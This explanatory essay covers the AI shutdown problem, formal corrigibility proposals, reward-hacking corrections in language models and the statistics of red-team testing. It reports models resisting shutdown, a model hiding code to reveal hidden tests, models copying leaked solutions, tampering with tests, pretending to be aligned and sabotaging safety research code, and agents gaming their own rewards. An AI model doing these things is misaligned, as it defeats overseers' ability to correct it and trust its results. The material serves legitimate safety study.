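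Here E is the expected value. The first part of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects exactly E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not the button is pressed.

This meets the first condition because f is constant once someone has pressed the button, so the agent still does best by shutting down. It also meets the fifth, but in an odd way, because the agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will ever press the button. It also solves the problem in the table above, because the agent will not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

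### Machines that ignore the button

The correction fails the fourth condition. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machines stop when someone presses the button lowers the normal objective by 0.1 points, and U_S subtracts 1,000 points if they do not stop.

| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
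|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction f gives back the 1,000 points, so the agent saves 0.1 points and lets the machines ignore the button. A larger penalty in U_S would not help, because f would give that back too. This is hard to repair because the same compensation also makes the agent indifferent to the button. A different version by Armstrong avoids the problem, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

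The second and third conditions fail in a subtler way. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The agent receives 10 points for heads and 10 points in compensation after tails, so it builds the arm, which violates the third condition. If an existing arm pressed the button on heads, the agent would remove it, which violates the second. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people shut it down.

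Armstrong's original method was less vulnerable to this problem. It compared outcomes with the same history up to X, and he recommended using a quantum measurement for X so that its probability would stay fixed. But an agent can influence when people press a button. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but they leave that idea to future work.

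The fourth and fifth conditions also conflict, because they do not settle how much of its normal objective the agent should sacrifice to keep itself stoppable. An agent willing to sacrifice all of it might spend vast resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Shutdown is also hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it immediately let go of its machinery.

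### Later repairs and doubts about the problem

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to construct agents that meet all five conditions and a sixth. It also describes a case where an agent provably meets them but is still less corrigible than people would like, so the conditions may be incomplete.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) abandons the third condition and proposes giving an agent the goal of shutting down. Such an agent would press its own off button if it could reach it. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone, which would also warn people about its capabilities. It could manipulate people into shutting it down, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this danger is not so serious.

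In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that researchers have shown the problem to be hard in the cases that matter most, when an agent is about to cause a catastrophe. He discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024) that generalises the example with 10 and 11 points. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. People might reject that assumption, and Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat what he finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent could also have other goals, such as respecting people's preferences, that outweigh its reasons to keep running.

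The experimental evidence is mixed. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad found, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively, and an instruction that put shutdown above everything else brought Grok 4 down to 2%. Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad stresses that this was a single task in which no significant harm was at stake. The same caveat applies to the remedies, since the results do not establish that a sentence in the prompt would work when the agent has much more to lose.

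### Ranking safety instead of pricing it

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes ranking safety above the task. Suppose an agent can earn 10 task points by leaving its off switch alone, or 40 by disabling it. If the objective is a weighted sum in which an intact switch counts for 20 points, leaving it alone scores 30 and disabling it scores 40, so the agent disables it. Under a strict ordering, the agent first compares its options by whether the switch stays intact and considers task points only to break ties, so it leaves the switch alone.

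As with the vase penalties, a higher weight would fix this case but fail again if disabling the switch earned enough points. The strict ordering protects the switch no matter how many points disabling it would earn.

If task scores can only range from 0 to 100, however, any weight above 100 makes the same choices as a strict ordering when outcomes are certain. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weights in this way. His agent maximises

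U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

with the largest weight, α₁, on the first value and the smallest on the last.

| Value | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or shutting down without it |
| U₂, access to the switch | 0 if the move leaves the expected chance that the switch works unchanged, otherwise below 0 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 |
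| U₄, low impact | 0 if the auxiliary goals are unaffected, down to −1 |
| U₅, the task | Between −B and B |

U₄ is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot observe everything. In some simpler settings, a large enough penalty coefficient guarantees safety. It works on the same principle as these weights, since no possible gain elsewhere can make up for the loss.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can satisfy all five conditions in every environment where the agent can either shut down and earn nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward and earn more than twice the normal maximum at every step. His own weighted sum is also a single number, but this result doesn't rule it out, largely because his guarantee is for a game in which no action can replace the reward.

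### The theorem and what it assumes

In the one-round game, the assistant and a human each observe part of the situation. The assistant may send a message, and then it acts at once, which disables the switch, or shuts down, or proposes an action and waits. If it waits, the human either approves the action or shuts it down. Nayebi requires

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. The theorem then states that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements and has the lowest possible impact. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can.

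For example, let B be 1 and c be 0.5, and let the weights be 50, 40, 30, 20 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises U₁ from −1 to +1, which adds 100 points. In the worst case, the agent loses 60 points on truthfulness, 20 on impact and 2 on the task, so waiting is still better by at least 18 points. Similar comparisons give margins of 38 points for telling the truth and 8 for low impact.

The theorem covers less than the five conditions suggest. An optimal agent never acts without asking, so a person has to approve everything it does. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a heavy "safety tax" by reducing performance, and constant approval would be an obvious example. In the multi-round version, the rules of the game guarantee shutdown whenever either player chooses it, and every agent the assistant creates inherits its values. The first and fourth conditions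 therefore hold partly by assumption, whereas the building-site example was about an agent that might not pass on its obedience.

Corrigibility also does not ensure good results. Nayebi gives the example of a person who approves every action, although acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. The agent meets Nayebi's conditions and still does harm. To prove that people benefit in the one-round game, he has to assume that they shut the agent down whenever they should expect its action to be worse than shutting down.

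### Learning the five values

A real system would have to learn the five values from data, and this is probably the most serious objection to the proof. Nayebi gives a bound that allows for errors. With margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (e_plan + 4e_model)

Here e_plan is how far the policy falls short of the best expected score, and e_model is the largest error in the learned objective. The first bracket is about 0.207 in the example, so if both errors are 0.02, the probability of failure is at most 2.1%.

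But the weights multiply any errors in the values. If the system misjudges deference by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, the total can be wrong by 0.5 and the bound rises to 42%. Increasing the weight on deference widens its margin but also magnifies this error.

The error must also be small in every possible history, not just on average. A network that scores truthfulness accurately on its training data may still give the wrong score to an unusual kind of misleading statement, and an agent that maximises the learned score has an incentive to find such statements. A strategy that gets around a patch can then return in a form that the network fails to detect.

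Nayebi accepts much of this. He describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of getting enough data and generalising from it, and argues that his design moves the risk of reward hacking into the quality of the evaluations, where before it was hidden in competing incentives. For language models, he suggests measuring deference by the probability of the token that ends a response, and truthfulness by checking facts against retrieved documents. He says the methods for truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (fragments of text), but still need to scale to agents that use tools for hours. Separate values also let developers test each one and see which is failing.

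### Many rounds

The guarantee gets much weaker over many rounds. The bound still grows in proportion to the error, but it is also multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

where T is the number of rounds and γ is the discount factor. For ten rounds and γ = 0.3, this is about 73,000. Designers can meet the conditions by adjusting the weights only if γ is below one-third, or lower still if c is less than 1. At one-third, a reward two rounds away already counts for just a ninth as much as one now. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, that is, limiting their size. Clipping every round to the same range would not be enough, because it would shrink the safety margin along with the later rewards.

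He also claims that people benefit on balance over many rounds, but his bound requires the expected task value to be at least B even in the worst round. Since B is also the highest possible value, the task would have to go perfectly and the total error would have to be zero.

A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of his results, raised a more general objection to strict ordering. If outcomes are uncertain, an agent that maximises expected values in strict order will in practice consider only the first one. It would give up any amount of task performance to raise the chance of an intact switch from 99.99% to 99.991%. Nayebi replied that his safety values are tests of a single step. The agent satisfies deference by waiting, whatever happens later, and only the task requires it to look far ahead. The commenter agreed that the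 formalism achieves this, but thought it would be hard to build a real system that is so short-sighted about safety. Nayebi's reply also suggests that a better bound for many rounds might be possible, because the published proof allows for the worst possible later losses on all five values.

### Agents that no program can check

An attacker could overwrite the five values, so Nayebi asks whether a program could check the agent afterwards. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program P, one could build an agent that runs P and misbehaves if and only if P finishes. A universal checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. The result does not rule out proofs about particular agents, including agents designed to be easy to check.

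Nayebi proposes a practical test that simulates the agent many times over a fixed number of steps. His definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be zero. But the test passes an agent if the estimated probability is below one-quarter, so an agent that commits a violation in 10% of runs would usually pass.

### The cost of a long list of values

Nayebi has a separate argument for keeping the number of values small. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, he treats alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some of them people, must come to approximately agree on M objectives. An earlier text of the work, Nayebi (2025), proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

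M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, where ε is the disagreement they can tolerate. This holds even if all of them are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With one person, one AI system and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 130 bits for five objectives and 13,000 for 500, apart from a constant factor.

If each patch adds an objective that people and the system must agree on, a longer list takes more effort to agree on, and Nayebi recommends a few values that do not depend on settling all of ethics. But the effort grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so the formula does not make a list of 500 terms impractical. The effort becomes prohibitive if M is astronomically large, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Terms that overlap may also take less effort than the worst case.

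The number of situations that the agents must distinguish may matter more. Nayebi's further bounds grow with this number, and for agents with limited computing power, the work needed to agree about rare events can grow exponentially. He concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large environments, and that developers should concentrate on the situations where failures would be worst. Short lists of values have the same problem. Replacing 500 narrow penalties with one value called truthfulness reduces M, but the system still has to recognise a lie in every situation where it might tell one.

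A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* objected that language models already learn a lot about human values from their training text, so developers may only need to point to what the model knows. Nayebi answered that the lower bound applies no matter where the system gets the information. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to get than others.

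## Correcting reward hacking in language models

Developers have spent years correcting reward hacking in real language models, so there is more evidence about how well patches work for this problem than for the shutdown button.

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which each response receives a reward. The reward may come from a grader, which can be a program that tests the model's code or another language model that scores the response against written instructions. For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, developers often use a learned reward model. People compare pairs of responses, a second neural network learns to predict which one they prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward.

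Tests may accept a faulty program, and a reward model may give a high score to a strange response unlike any in the human comparisons it was trained on. Developers have added a correction for each kind of error.

| Correction | What it was a response to |
|---|---|
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | Odd or garbled text that a reward model scored highly |
| Length penalty | Padded answers, because reward models often favour longer ones |
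| Repaired test environment | Models that copied the solution from leftover files or tampered with the tests |
| Grader that marks down known exploits | Responses that passed a weak check without doing the task |

### Penalties for drift and length

With the drift penalty, the model maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward. The trained model gives the response a probability of π(y|x), the starting model gave it π₀(y|x), and β is the penalty coefficient. Averaged over the model's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training makes a response 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46 points.

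The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). For example, the starting model might write a clear answer about half the time, a padded one about half the time, and, once in a million times, a string of nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores very highly.

| Response | Reward | Starting model | Best policy, β = 2 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
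|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 2 | 50% | 38% | 27% | 4% |
| Padded answer | 3 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 28% |
| Nonsense | 10 | 0.0001% | 0.004% | 0.2% | 68% |

Without the penalty, the best policy would write only nonsense. A coefficient of 1 nearly eliminates the nonsense because the starting model hardly ever wrote it, but padding becomes more common because the starting model already padded half its answers. The penalty would also suppress a brilliant answer that was as rare as the nonsense and scored as highly.

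A length penalty directly discourages padding. If a padded answer scores 1 point higher than a clear one but is 200 words longer, a penalty of 0.01 points per word reduces its relative score by 2 points, so the clear answer wins. But some questions need the extra 200 words, and the longer answer must then score over 2 points higher before the penalty to be preferred.

Neither penalty corrects the reward model, which still gives the nonsense 10 points. If β is too small or the mistaken reward is large enough, the language model produces the nonsense again.

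### Repairing environments and graders

A test environment consists of a task and everything the model can reach while working on it, including files, tools and the tests that decide the reward. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often the tests accept wrong work on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. A language model tried to write code that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct repair. Claude Sonnet 4 managed this on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8% over three runs. Repairing every task that the older model could exploit would therefore still leave at least a third of the tasks open to the newer one.

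Answers can leak to models in ordinary ways. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models looked up bug fixes in a project's version history or found copies of the code they were meant to write in other folders. In one early training run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of coding tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so much of the reward was teaching the model to search for copies. The researchers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files against tampering.

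A language model used as a grader was also too lenient towards invalid uses of tools, which contributed to repeated collapses in the reward on another group of tasks. The researchers tightened the checks, shortened the attempts and gave zero reward to any attempt with a malformed tool call. Training then remained stable from step 170 to step 270. The changes probably fixed the instability, but a stable reward is weak evidence against hacking, because a model that hacks consistently also gets a stable reward.

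Removing a leaked solution is usually better than penalising its use, because a penalty leaves the solution available to the model and depends on the grader detecting its use. Removal works however well the model searches, but finding every copy is difficult. After its models had broken into real organisations during tests, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour.

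OpenAI gave similar advice on 29 September 2026, two months after it found that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI regards not rewarding hacks as the first line of defence. It recommends that both AI agents and people review training datasets, and that developers tune graders to penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. Penalising only what an overseer can see may teach a model to conceal its misbehaviour, and OpenAI advises hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders.

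This advice covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought following the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but worried about "the enumeration pattern", presumably the attempt to list every risk. OpenAI does not rely on the corrections alone. It explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm.

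### Three scores for one model

A grader can mark down an exploit only if it detects it, and someone still has to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

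| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure may be too low, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, or too high, because any cheating METR missed counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

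METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. Any steps OpenAI had taken to correct reward hacking by then had not eliminated it.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking is a more serious problem if it teaches a model to misbehave on other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about several hacks, through its prompt or extra training documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those hacks. The model learned to hack, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than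 it was, although it was not rewarded for any of this. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Later safety training removed only part of the misbehaviour. The researchers trained the model on ordinary chat prompts with rewards based on human preferences. It then behaved well in tests that resembled those chats but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better. As with the cleaning robot's patches, the chat examples fitted both the rule the developers wanted and a narrower one.

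In another remedy, called inoculation prompting, the researchers left the reward unchanged but added a line to the training prompt that described hacking as acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that the model associates hacking with being untrustworthy, and permission to hack weakens this association.

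This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to secure a model by perfecting its reward. The model had the same reward and hacked almost all the time with and without the extra line, yet it turned out very differently in the two cases. The penalties in an objective therefore do not fully determine what a model learns from it.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the effect with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. They then measured misbehaviour in simulated situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law.

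Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never did. When the training prompt said "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still hacked but scored about as well on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never hacked. Repairing the faulty tests before training also prevented the rise in misbehaviour and, unlike the prompt, kept the model from learning to hack.

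Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same view of hacking before it learned to hack. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this view and passed every direct test of whether the training had worked, defending the view in debates and under hostile prompting. But once it had learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had learned to hack without seeing the documents. On a scale where higher is worse, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

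The evidence on inoculation prompting is mostly favourable. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a small model entirely on examples of reward hacking. With two of the four prompts that asked for hacks, the model did better than it had before training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time during training, when an instruction encouraged it, and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication of the Anthropic study, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), which found no measurable benefit. Developers who rely on the technique should check that it works on their own model.

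The spread of misbehaviour may also have limits. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog post, describes a study that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. It hacked and cheated on many other graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on requests unrelated to grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to comply by telling it that they would grade its answer and making the grader visible. A safety test that looks nothing like a graded task might therefore miss the problem.

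### Ten failures, corrected one at a time

The best evidence for correcting failures individually comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that would correct ten failures in small open models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
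- complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output
- seeking power through covert or harmful actions
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the code, and a monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on test data or copying a stronger model. Each method had about 30 minutes to train the target model on a single processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again. The agents mostly proposed new training data and training objectives. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers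 that did not give in to the user.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each benchmark measured the share of the gap that a method closed between the baseline, which is the model's score before the correction, and a perfect score of 1. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 0.33. This makes it hard to do well by fixing one narrow version of a failure.

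The agents improved this score for all ten failures, and three further tests suggest that the improvements generalised beyond the benchmarks. The leading method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an automated audit where one language model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and judges the responses, the corrected models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of the tests seems to have been important.

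Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues interpret this comparison cautiously, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150.

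The methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In side experiments on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23.3% of the gap in one comparison and 29.4% in another. The models' scores for following instructions also fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their tests could miss a fall of around 10 points.

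Monitoring found that the automated researchers hacked their own rewards in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a confirmed case of cheating.

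### Whether a correction reaches other failures

These tests measured whether a correction works on new examples of the same failure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen benchmarks that involve the same mechanism as the original ones. They distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that follows an instruction to lie, and note that a fix for one may not help with the other. Success on the unseen benchmarks therefore does not show that correcting deception also reduces, for example, power seeking.

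Correcting one failure can worsen another, so Chen and colleagues handled all ten together when they applied the approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They used Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, as the automated researcher, and they rejected any method that made one of the ten failures significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method reached an alignment score of 65% with only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% score is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures that the automated researcher was trying to correct.

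Supporters of patching can reasonably cite these results against the claim that blocked strategies always return. If a failure is well understood and several different tests can measure it, repeated correction can produce improvements that extend to unfamiliar cases. Correction is also becoming cheap, with an automated researcher costing roughly $4 an hour. But these agents need a benchmark to improve on, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may not have one. They also did not test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which models learn many of their hacks. Anthropic repeats this limitation in its summary of the work.

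*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate because methods are tested against fixed benchmarks. This argument is reasonable for the ten failures, but it depends on how well the benchmarks represent the behaviour people care about, and choosing them still takes human judgment.

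The thezvi post *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* argues that repeated correction can work if each incident helps developers find the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches one issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb".

OpenAI researchers have tried to train broad traits into a model by adding a small amount of training on realistic conversations that tested truthfulness, humility about what one knows, fairness, concern for people's well-being and a few similar qualities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking and deception, and the trained model was harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful further training. This is more direct evidence that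 a correction can reduce failures it did not target, but nobody has yet compared the approach with automated correction of the same failures in the same model.

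## How much safety a clean test record shows

Developers judge their corrections by testing the corrected model. If a test finds no failures, there may be none, or the test may have been unlikely to find them. It is reassuring if a cleaning robot breaks nothing in a room full of vases, but not if the room is empty, because even a robot that smashes every vase it meets would pass that test.

The likelihood ratio expresses this difference as a number:

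ratio = P(clean result if the system is dangerous) / P(clean result if the system is safe)

To get the odds that a system is dangerous after a clean test result, multiply the odds before the test by the probability that a dangerous system passes divided by the probability that a safe one does. If this ratio is 1, the result is no evidence either way. Suppose danger and safety seem equally likely before the test, and a safe system always passes. If the test would catch a dangerous system 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.1, and a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 9%. If it would catch one only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.95, and the probability falls only to 49%.

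### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, testers can ask how large p could be before such a record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

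p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model responds safely to all of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 5,700 harmful responses.

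The probability that the true rate is below 0.57% depends on both the test results and how plausible higher rates were before the test. The rule ignores that prior plausibility, so its bound does not mean that this probability is 95%.

### Common harms and rare harms

Kaur's paper is about red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. It is a single-author preprint, but the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check it with a calculator.

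One standard is that a dangerous system should have less than a 5% chance of passing. If "dangerous" means a harm rate of 1%, this takes 299 prompts, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. A harder task is to tell a dangerous system from one that does harm half as often, since the better system may also fail. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

where p is the harm rate of the worse system. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A clean record would lower the probability of the worse rate from 50% to only 44%.

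| Harm rate of the worse system | Clean prompts for under a 5% chance of passing | To halve the odds against a system half as harmful | To cut those odds to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Testers need about ten times as many prompts for a harm that is ten times rarer. They choose the rates in the left column as hypotheses. They do not know the model's real rate, so they cannot use the table to look up how safe the model is.

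The strength of evidence testers need depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, release is worthwhile only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. To reach that threshold from even odds, testers need 915 clean prompts if the worse rate is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur also calculates that with at most 100,000 independent prompts, even a clean record could not halve the odds for any rate below about 0.0014%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates well. But if one is, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence, which might include a proof. Counting borderline responses as failures can also help, because it makes failures more common and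 their absence more informative, but the result then applies to this broader definition of harm.

### A single failure

Kaur claims that, with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the safer model, although the abstract describes the clean record as "outweighing" the failure, which could be misread to mean that they support opposite conclusions. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate should fail two or three times. A clean record therefore divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, and a record with one failure divides them by about 7.

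When both rates are lower, a failure is evidence that the model is less safe, as one would expect. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. This is stronger evidence than a clean record, which multiplies them by 0.77. By Kaur's formulas, a failure is evidence against the model but weaker evidence than a clean record only if the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

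A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce a harmful response. If such responses are rare, a clean record is very weak evidence that the model can't produce them, because a model that can would usually pass too.

### Procedures that need few trials

A few attempts by a skilled team may reveal more than thousands of benchmark prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, and two failed campaigns reduce the odds of danger to 1/81 of what they were. To match one failed campaign, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts when distinguishing a model failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

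If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio after one failed campaign is 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five failed campaigns then provide less evidence than one failed campaign of the more discriminating kind. Red teams often report their attack success rate, which doesn't reveal this difference because it would be 90% against a dangerous model in both cases. These percentages are invented. One caption in the preprint wrongly gives the difference between the two kinds of campaign as two orders of magnitude, but the preprint's own numbers give a factor of about five per campaign.

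Testers can use a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, to estimate a testing campaign's success rate against dangerous models. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Estimating the success rate against acceptable models is harder.

The number of campaigns must also be accurate. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous response, has run one trial. A second trial must start over with another expert or a different random seed and use no information from the first.

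### Eight test suites

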